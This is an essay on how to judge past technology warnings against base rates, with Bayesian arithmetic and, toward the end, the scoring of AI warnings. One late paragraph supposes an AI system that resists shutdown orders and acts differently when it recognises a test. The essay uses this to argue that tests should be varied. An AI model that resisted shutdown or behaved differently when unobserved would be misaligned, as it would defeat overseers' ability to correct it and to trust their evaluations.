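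Nobody seems to have compiled a list of past warnings scored by whether they proved right. Pessimists Archive collects news clippings of past alarms, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng praised it for covering "many beneficial innovations", such as electricity, bicycles and elevators. As with Lewis's list, readers can't get a base rate from it if it leaves out the alarms that proved right. AI Impacts, a research project, lists events that activists used to argue that other technologies were dangerous. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) collects newspaper and magazine promises that an invention would solve some great social problem. If someone scored both the alarms and the promises, we could compare the pessimists' record with the optimists'.

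### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough check of past warnings so far covers health and the environment. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) used a literature search and expert interviews to find 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), published in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, lists every case and its verdict.

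They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban, restriction or warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| **Unresolved** | 32 | Mobile phones |
| **No authority acted** | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
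| **Critics defined the risk too narrowly** | 7 | Nuclear power, where they considered accidents and leaks but not waste |
| **The remedy had risks of its own** | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism |
| **Genuine false alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American producers had to label it. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't affect people the same way. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found in 1981 that such food was safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably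 because the weather had changed.

The remaining false alarm was swine flu. Swine flu and the corn blight are both natural diseases, so only two of the four false alarms were fears of a technology.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the flu of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Some also believed that severe strains came back after sixty or seventy years, and almost sixty had passed since 1918.

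President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The advisory committee never openly discussed this, although its leading members thought too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers; four had minor symptoms and two had none.

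About 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six patients had died. The disease affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

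The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which cost roughly another $100 million. In return the country got a nationwide system for tracking disease, and doctors learned much more about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The 1976 swine flu warning was false, but the concern may have been warranted. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, while officials expected the 1976 vaccinations to cost $135 million. If vaccinating everyone would have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic, the program was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above 7%. The vaccinations ended up costing about $224 million, which raises that threshold to 11%. Hansen and Tickner also think it far from obvious, even in hindsight, that President Ford overreacted.

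### How the definition changes the rate

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But their definition of a false alarm excludes every warning that regulators ignored, even if the warning was wrong.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link. No health agency restricted the vaccine, so the case is not one of the four, but British parents acted on the warning and fewer children got the vaccine. A count of how often warnings are wrong has to include this case, even though a count of how often regulators overreact can leave it out.

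Here is how the share of false alarms changes with the rule, using the verdicts in the 2013 list.

| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulated false alarms, out of all cases** | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| **Regulated false alarms, out of those plus real risks** | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| **Adding the 11 ignored warnings, out of all cases** | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| **Adding the 11 ignored warnings, out of those plus real risks** | 15 | 43 | 35% |
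| **Also assuming that every unresolved warning is false** | 47 | 88 | 53% |

The looser count is also flawed, because regulators can ignore a true warning. The 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections. Reclassifying it as a real risk lowers the 35% to 33%.

None of these figures is a base rate for warnings in general, since all 88 cases were listed because somebody had called them false alarms. Adding warnings that everyone now accepts would lower the share of false ones, and adding silly alarms that nobody bothered to rebut would raise it.

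The sociologist Allan Mazur used a more suitable sample, described in Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 from a collection of public controversies about technology compiled by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless. With a generation's hindsight, Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, so 42% were false alarms, eight or nine times the share in the strictest count above. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, and it was not random because all 31 warnings had become controversial.

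### Weaknesses in the study

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, several of them by critics of regulation. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because critics looking for needless regulation had good reason to pick their best examples, and the evidence still pointed to a real danger in about a third of those.

The people who scored the cases also favored precaution. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's series, published in 2001, covered only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The chapter on false alarms was meant to fill this gap, but it also argues for more precaution. Its definition of a false alarm is also hard to meet, because scientists can rarely be confident that something does no harm. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer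 had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study classified many uncertain risks as real. In his view, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. The study does seem to have classified some risks as real too readily. One is monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. If half of the 28 risks classified as real were unresolved, the 13% in the table would become 22% and the 35% would become 52%.

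Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their verdicts so that others could check them. Acid rain is one case where people could disagree. A 1996 US government assessment found that acid rain had harmed some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests, but was not known to have harmed most others. The danger was real, but anyone who had expected forests to die everywhere was wrong.

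A warning can be both true and overblown. *Health Scares*, a research review, defines a scare by the gap between perceived and actual risk, and its examples include hormone replacement therapy. Hansen and colleagues list the link between that therapy and breast cancer as a real risk. A scoring sheet should therefore record both how much harm people predicted and how much occurred.

### Mobile phones since 2013

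Some verdicts may also be out of date. Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones unresolved, partly because researchers knew little about the effects of more than ten years of use. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed radiofrequency fields, which phones emit, as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011, according to KEMF (2026), a German centre that follows this research.

The evidence on cancer since then is mostly reassuring. In New Zealand the rate of glioma, a type of brain tumour, fell slightly between 1995 and 2020, while mobile phones became almost universal. According to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*, those figures reasonably rule out a 15% rise in risk for all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. In 2026 Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, summarised a large French appraisal under the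 title *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer*.

A review of 63 papers, done for WHO, found no higher risk of glioma or of four other tumours among phone users. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* criticises WHO's programme and objects that a companion review on oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, excluded about 99.5% of the relevant research. But this objection concerns a possible mechanism and doesn't explain why brain tumours did not increase.

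The evidence that phones do not cause brain cancer now probably passes the 67% mark. Counting that warning as a false alarm would add one to the looser count and raise the share of false alarms from 35% to 36%, so a single verdict makes little difference. The strict count would stay at four unless some government had regulated phones to prevent cancer.

Other claims about phones remain open. Environmental Health News' *Scientific review links cell phone radiation to negative pregnancy outcomes* (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia, Johns Hopkins and Cornell found evidence suggesting that the radiation poses risks such as preterm birth. The finding needs confirmation because low-quality studies have plagued this field (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, 2026). The International Agency for Research on Cancer plans to reassess radiofrequency fields by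 2029. The case of hormone-disrupting chemicals is also unresolved, and scorers should recheck it against WHO's *State of the Science of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals 2026* (2026), which covers the research since 2012.

### Five warnings about technology

Most of the 88 cases concern foods, drugs and chemicals that might harm some of the people exposed to them. Five other well-known warnings are closer in scale to the fears about AI.

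In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used them. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The ozone layer has begun to recover. The warning was correct and governments acted on it, but it appears among the 88 because critics of regulation had called it a false alarm.

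Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Programmers, who had created the problem, warned that payrolls, banks and power stations could fail. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. The claim that uncorrected programs would make mistakes was right, and people prevented most of those mistakes. Some commentators also made a separate claim, that society would break down despite the repairs, and they were wrong.

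In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, one of the inventors of the technique, asked colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under strict safety rules. Researchers then tested the danger and found it much smaller than they had feared, so governments relaxed the rules. The warning about these experiments was mostly false, and acting on it caused some delay. The separate claim that someone will one day engineer a catastrophic germ remains open.

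The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario called "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, spread the fear in *Wired* in 2000. Around 2005 some campaigners expected advanced nanotechnology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. The engineering proved far too difficult, and nobody has built such a machine. Grady and Castro point out that *Wired* published a calmer sequel eight years after Joy's article, but a magazine's change of tone is not evidence about the machines. The prediction about timing was false, and governments largely ignored it. Whether such machines would be dangerous if they existed is unresolved.

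In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was wrong. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, while new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests in Asia. Governments acted on fears like his, and in the mid-1970s India sterilised more than 6 million men in a single year, many of them under pressure. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, forecast that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued. That forecast can't be settled until 2072. In his CSIS commentary, Lewis lists "the population bomb" and "peak oil" together as catastrophes that never occurred, without separating claims whose date has passed from those whose date has not.

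| Warning | Who warned | Had they built it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone loss** | Academic chemists | No | Right and heeded |
| **Year 2000: uncorrected programs will fail** | Programmers | Yes | Prevented |
| **Year 2000: society will break down anyway** | Commentators | Mostly no | False and acted on by a few households |
| **Gene-splicing experiments will spread disease** | Biologists | Yes | Mostly false and acted on |
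| **Self-replicating machines will arrive soon** | Campaigners and a software engineer | No, nobody has | False and ignored |
| **Mass famine in the 1970s** | A biologist | No | False and acted on |
| **Growth will end by 2072** | Computer modellers | No | Unresolved |

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act on a true warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. If a town raises its flood wall after an engineer's warning and the river then stays low, the warning may seem foolish, although everyone would see that the engineer was right if the river rose to just below the new top. Anyone who counts a warning as false whenever no catastrophe followed will therefore undercount the warnings that did the most good.

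The opposite mistake is just as easy, because anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm. A scorer should credit a warning only if they can name what people did in response and show that the harm would otherwise have happened.

Sometimes part of the harm occurs before the remedy. The damage over Antarctica showed that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone. In 2009, NASA scientists used a computer model to estimate that without regulation, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Engineers testing for the year 2000 fault set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems, and some failed. A few faults were also missed. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got pregnant women's ages wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

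A scorer can also check whether precautions prevented a harm by looking at places that did little or nothing. Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, including in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the American vaccinations can't explain its absence. Italy and South Korea did much less than the United States to repair their computers for the year 2000, and they had few problems. They depended less on old software and could use corrected programs from abroad, but some of the American spending was probably still unnecessary.

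What happens after precautions end is also evidence of whether a warning was right. After governments relaxed the rules on gene splicing, laboratories did far more of it and factories began growing engineered bacteria to make insulin, but no epidemic followed. If the rules had been preventing serious harm from ordinary experiments, some of that harm should have appeared once they were relaxed.

Nitrites in bacon show how modest measures can hide a warning's success. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can turn into nitrosamines, which cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to stop nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics later named nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares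 of recent times, but the safety of bacon made under the new rules is poor evidence that earlier bacon was safe.

### Features of warnings that proved right

Mazur searched his 31 cases for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings to believe. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true when they came on their own than when the news was already full of health threats. According to Resources, the amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

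These signs have exceptions. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT. She wrote as a journalist outside any scientific institution, soon after the public had been through a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries. Her warning fails both of Mazur's tests, yet Hansen and Tickner count DDT as a real risk. The warning about saccharin came from laboratory studies of rats, but it was false.

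The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 13 of 16 warnings from scientists (81%) were true, against 5 of 15 from everyone else (33%). If a later review found that two of the scientists' true warnings were false and one of the other group's false warnings was true, the gap would shrink to 69% against 40%. Mazur also tested the signs on the same cases in which he found them, so someone needs to test them on new ones.

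Warnings from people who built the technology aren't clearly more likely to be right either. Programmers were right about the year 2000 fault, while the biologists who invented gene splicing overestimated its dangers. Both groups knew their subject well enough to say exactly what might go wrong, which made their warnings quick to check. Hansen and Tickner likewise found few similarities in when and why people came to believe in the danger across the four false alarms they studied.

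With only five famous technology cases, anyone who already knows the outcomes can find some feature that seems to explain them. For example, the warnings that held up described something that already existed and that others could test. Chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone, and programmers could change a computer's clock to see whether its software failed. The warnings about famine and self-replicating machines depended on guesses about what farmers and engineers would achieve by a certain date, which is where Landau-Taylor thinks predictions of doom usually go wrong. But the gene-splicing warning was also testable, and it mostly failed.

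A stronger study would choose the features first and then draw the warnings at random. Researchers who compared regulation in Europe and the United States built a list of almost 3,000 risks and picked 100 at random. Sampling warnings about technology the same way, and having people who disagree about regulation score them, would give a far better estimate of how often such warnings are right.

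## Working out how much past false alarms should lower a probability

A forecaster who has counted past warnings still has to turn the count into a probability. The past is reassuring in two ways. No invention has wiped out humanity, which is some reason to expect that the next one won't. Many warnings about inventions were also false, which is a reason to give a new warning less weight. People often treat these as one reason, but their effects on the probability have to be calculated separately, and neither can reduce it to zero.

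### A record with no catastrophe

Suppose ten past inventions might have seemed likely to cause extinction, and none did. Dividing zero catastrophes by ten gives a risk of zero for the eleventh. That can't be right, since even someone who has driven to work ten times without crashing can still crash tomorrow.

Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior, which is what the forecaster believed before looking at the record. Freitas-Groff uses a standard one, Beta(0.5, 0.5). It has the same effect as adding one imaginary invention to the count, half of which caused a catastrophe and half of which didn't. If *k* of *n* real inventions caused a catastrophe, the estimate for the next one is

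(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

When *k* is zero, this equals 1/(2*n* + 2).

A forecaster can also work out, without a prior, which levels of risk are hard to reconcile with the record. If every invention has the same chance *r* of causing extinction, people survive *n* of them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That probability drops below 1% when *r* is higher than 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

| Inventions survived | Estimate for the next one | Risks that would produce so clean a record less than 1% of the time |
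|---|---|---|
| **10** | 4.5% | Above 37% |
| **92** | 0.5% | Above 4.9% |

Ten harmless inventions therefore give little reassurance. If each had carried a one in three risk of extinction, people would still have had a 1.7% chance of surviving all ten. If each had carried a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of surviving them all would fall to 1% only after about 4,600 inventions.

Both rows of the table describe the same history. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-scale catastrophe. His results for the first ten years after an invention correspond to about 92 inventions if he counts them individually, and 10 if he groups them into distinct categories. The fifty-year figures are slightly higher, presumably because the newest inventions haven't been around that long.

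Using the smaller count of past false alarms is usually safer. For example, someone who lists the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as separate false alarms counts the absence of a large nuclear war twice.

### How the prior decides the result

The estimated probability of catastrophe depends on the prior as much as on the count. A Beta prior has two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act as counts of imaginary catastrophes and imaginary harmless inventions. If *k* of *n* past inventions were catastrophic, the estimate is (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

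| Prior | Estimate with no record | After 10 harmless inventions | After 92 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta(1, 1): every level of risk is equally likely** | 50% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| **Beta(0.5, 0.5): Freitas-Groff's choice** | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| **Beta(0.1, 9.9): catastrophe is unlikely to begin with** | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The same history can support any answer from 0.1% to 8.3%. Because *k* is zero, the top of the fraction contains only the imaginary catastrophes the forecaster put there. More harmless inventions shrink the estimate, but only a real catastrophe could show whether the forecaster started with a sensible number. Another reason Freitas-Groff's results are probably too high is that they start from 50%, which few people would believe about an invention chosen at random.

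A clean record is much more informative when it is long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies similar reasoning to the 200,000 years or more that our species has existed. If natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting this long. The yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, because a higher risk would have given us less than a one in ten chance of surviving. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

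These limits cover only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that they cannot offer the same guarantee about nuclear or biological war. The same is true of AI, because humans lived those two hundred thousand years without it, so their survival is not evidence that AI is safe.

### Treating a warning as evidence

Now suppose someone warns that a technology is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule uses it to update a probability, and is simplest with odds:

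odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, one technology in 100 is dangerous, so the odds of danger are 1 to 99. If 90% of dangerous technologies and 30% of harmless ones prompt warnings, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds after a warning are then 3 to 99, or a probability of 2.9%.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 technologies are dangerous, and that a more demanding kind of warning, perhaps one that comes with test results anyone can check, appears for 90% of the dangerous ones but only 5% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 18. The warning appears for 90 dangerous technologies and 495 harmless ones, so it raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 15%.

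| | Dangerous technologies with a warning | Harmless technologies with a warning | Chance of danger, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary warning** | 90 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 | 2.9% |
| **More demanding warning** | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| **Warning from someone who fears everything** | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1% |

In this example 97% of ordinary warnings are false, but each one still triples the probability of danger. A sceptic therefore has to show that harmless technologies attract warnings about as often as dangerous ones do, rather than just that most past warnings were false.

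The calculation requires the share of harmless technologies that drew warnings, which nobody has measured. Mazur found that 42% of the health warnings he studied were mistaken, but that is a share of warnings rather than of harmless technologies. To get the required figure, a researcher would also have to list the harmless technologies that nobody warned about, which collections of old alarms leave out.

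### Back to the prior, not to zero

Suppose a historian finds many more false alarms, and the forecaster raises the estimated share of harmless technologies that attract warnings from 30% to 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of danger falls from 2.9% to 1.5%. If the share is 90%, warnings are equally common for harmless and dangerous technologies, and the probability returns to its starting value of 1%. Even if every harmless technology had attracted a warning, the probability would fall only to 0.9%.

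Frequent false alarms therefore make an alarm uninformative, which leaves the forecaster with the prior probability, not zero. For example, if a man says that every dog bites, his warning about the neighbour's dog gives us no reason to think it more or less likely to bite than any other dog.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses an argument by Ryan Briggs, who points out that many people have predicted the end of the world, often at the hands of gods, and as far as we know all were wrong. Most of them would presumably have made their predictions whether or not the world was in danger, which means their likelihood ratio was about 1. Their failures therefore justify ignoring the next prophet but are weak evidence that AI is safe. One response to Briggs is that today's arguments are much more sophisticated. That raises the likelihood ratio only if a sophisticated case is harder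 to make against a harmless technology than against a dangerous one, which is doubtful because clever people can make a case against almost anything.

False alarms can also lower the prior, because each one adds to the count of technologies that turned out to be harmless. A forecaster who has already included a false alarm in that count shouldn't lower the prior for it again.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the people giving them reached their views separately. In the example, two independent warnings would multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability to 8.3%. If the second person was only repeating the first, the probability would stay at 2.9%.

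### Where the prior could come from

A forecaster who uses a warning to set the prior and then updates on that warning counts the same evidence twice. Someone who starts from the share of feared technologies that proved dangerous has already taken the fear into account, so they should adjust only for what makes the new warning better or worse than the usual one.

Reference classes are the obvious source for a starting probability. Freitas-Groff used several, including other species and natural disasters, and got a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. A forecaster could also estimate how often AI systems cause small accidents and what share of those could have grown into large ones. Or they could multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to the disaster, as long as they leave out anything they plan to use as evidence later.

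None of these gives one reliable number, so it is best to run the calculation twice, starting from each end of the range. The likelihood ratios below are the same invented ones used earlier.

| Prior | After an ordinary warning (ratio 3) | After a more demanding warning (ratio 18) |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10,000** | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| **1 in 100** | 2.9% | 15% |
| **1 in 6** | 37.5% | 78% |

The choice of prior matters more here than the quality of the warning. Two people who agree on how strong a warning is as evidence can still reach probabilities of 0.2% and 78% if they start from different priors.

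The calculation also works backwards. Someone who starts at 1% and ends at 10% must think that the evidence about AI is 11 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they started at 1 in 10,000, that ratio would have to be more than 1,100. A reader could ask people who give high estimates, such as Hubinger, and people who give very low ones for their prior and their ratio.

### Cases that share a cause, and dangers that grow

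The clean-record formula assumes that each invention was an independent test, but some probably weren't. None of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons has caused extinction, partly because the great powers haven't fought an all-out war since 1945. If that one piece of luck or good judgment explains most of the record, ten harmless categories might count as only two independent cases. The estimate for the next invention would then be 1/6, or 17%, instead of 4.5%.

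AI may also lack a safeguard that protected people from past inventions. No earlier weapon could decide to attack, so each one needed people willing to use it. If people's reluctance to use those weapons kept us safe, the record of past false alarms is poor evidence about a machine that could attack without human help.

False alarms can share a cause. If most predictions of doom develop the same way, as Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium, a dozen false alarms may be closer to one mistake repeated a dozen times. They would be strong evidence about warnings that spread the same way but weak evidence about a warning with a different origin.

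Dependence between risks matters for the future too, because "AI" will be many systems. If each of 100 systems had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.5%. If the systems were so alike that either all or none of them would fail, the total risk would be 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's estimate rose by a factor of ten to a hundred when he treated each AI company, patent or publication as an additional, independent source of risk.

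The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from one invention to the next. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first of ten inventions had a 0.05% chance of causing extinction and that the chance doubled with each later one. The tenth would have a 25.6% chance. People would still survive all ten 57% of the time, so a clean record would be unsurprising. The formula would put the risk from the eleventh at 4.5%, when the true risk would be 51%.

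There is no proof that risk has grown this way, and safety can improve too. But technology has become more powerful, which is a good reason to give recent decades more weight than earlier centuries. That leaves fewer cases, so the estimate depends even more on the prior.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody would be left to look back on it.

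Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. Each has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption over a million years, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Eruptions happen on 500 planets and life survives on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The observers' records therefore understate the true rate by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the factor is

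(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates drawn from history for events that would certainly wipe us out. If people had a 90% chance of surviving an eruption, the factor would be only 1.06.

Ćirković and colleagues use this to criticise a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Some people feared that smashing particles together in these machines could destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years and the Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the Earth had been destroyed, we would not be here to observe it. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided this problem by using when the Earth formed. If such disasters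 were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster happened. The Earth formed fairly late, which implies a risk of less than one in a billion per year.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) accepts the arithmetic about the planets but argues that it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Suppose the disaster kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. People who see a blue sky will, on average, have recorded fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But a blue sky is also evidence that disasters are rare. The two effects cancel exactly, so people can ignore the colour of the sky and count disasters. The essay argues that the same reasoning should apply to our own survival.

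In a second example, one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. On one version of the shadow argument, you have learned nothing about which gun you hold, because you could not have observed any other result. Jonas Moss, a commenter, at first defended that view. In the essay's reply, you have to play again. Someone who had learned nothing wouldn't mind switching guns, but a player who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for a player who keeps the same gun.

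This reply is convincing, because an estimate that would get you killed is a bad one to act on. The essay finds that the shadow argument works only if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The second condition has no obvious justification, and Bostrom himself has written that conclusions of this kind deserve respect only if they don't depend much on which observers we choose. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, also argues against the effect.

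Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how large the bias could be if it were real. They modelled how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In their simplest model, allowing for the bias raised their upper limits on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two, however slow that process was. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would see a short history behind them, but ours is long. The bias became severe only when the model assumed that every species needs nearly the same time to develop science, close to the 200,000 years humans have existed, which they consider implausible.

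So survival counts as evidence, and the clean-record formula needs no special correction. If the shadow argument were right, the clean record would not count as evidence, and the forecaster would again be left with the prior probability, not zero.

### Why elections suit the method better

The worry that misinformation will swing an election avoids most of these problems. Countries hold many national elections every year, and people survive to study the results whether or not misinformation decided them. In the earlier invented example, falsehoods spread through a new medium decided two of 200 elections. The three priors in the table above would give estimates of 1.5%, 1.2% and 1.0% for the next one. The choice of prior hardly matters because the two observed cases outweigh the fraction of an imaginary case that the prior adds.

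Forecasters can also discard old cases and still have enough to make an estimate. Suppose they count only the elections held since convincing AI fakes became cheap, and find that fakes decided none of the 40. With Freitas-Groff's prior, the estimate for the next election is 1.2%, and a risk above 11% would be hard to reconcile with the record. After 40 more elections that fakes did not decide, those figures would fall to 0.6% and 5.6%. If fakes did decide one, the estimate would rise and officials could respond before the next election.

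Elections are imperfect trials because historians may disagree about what decided a close result, campaigns in different countries may use the same software, and the fakes are improving. But researchers can study each problem in the data, for instance by checking whether fakes have had a larger effect in recent elections than in earlier ones.

Loss of control has no comparable set of trials, because the systems people worry about most don't exist yet. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the yearly probability of an AI accident that would kill 8 billion people by extrapolating from reported accidents. The reports included so few deaths that none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data, and his estimates ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000.

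The arithmetic is more useful for individual steps towards the disaster. If engineers order an AI system to shut down 1,000 times and it always complies, the formula gives a 0.05% chance that it will resist next time, and a risk above 0.5% would be hard to believe. That result is useful for this system in these conditions, but 1,000 similar orders are far from 1,000 independent tests, particularly if the system can recognise a test and behave differently outside one. Its successor may also be more capable. Engineers would need to vary the tests, make them hard to recognise and repeat them for each new model before a clean record could justify much confidence.

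## Scoring the warnings and reassurances made about AI so far

Forecasters can also use AI's own record, because people have been warning about it for years and some of those warnings can now be checked. In December 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, moderated a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit and said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

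One defender of the advocates responded by asking on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody supplied one that met the defender's standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the defender's followers mostly shared the same views, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

The search did find demands for strict rules on models that now look harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed outside audits and tight security for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, because it thought they could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that threshold without disaster. A demand for precautions is not a prediction of disaster, but its threshold can still reflect a misjudgment about which models are dangerous.

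Some forecasts also aren't due yet. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. The defender accepted an earlier deadline, agreeing that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

We can score a warning about AI on the same sheet we use for older technologies, with two additions. First, we copy down the original words and check whether the warning was that something "could" happen or "will" happen. A "could" is almost impossible to prove wrong, so it deserves credit mainly when informed people denied it at the time. Second, we ask separately whether AI became capable of what the warning described, whether the misuse or misbehaviour happened, and whether it did a lot of harm.

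### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No lab stopped and no catastrophe followed, so people sometimes cite the letter as a failed prophecy.

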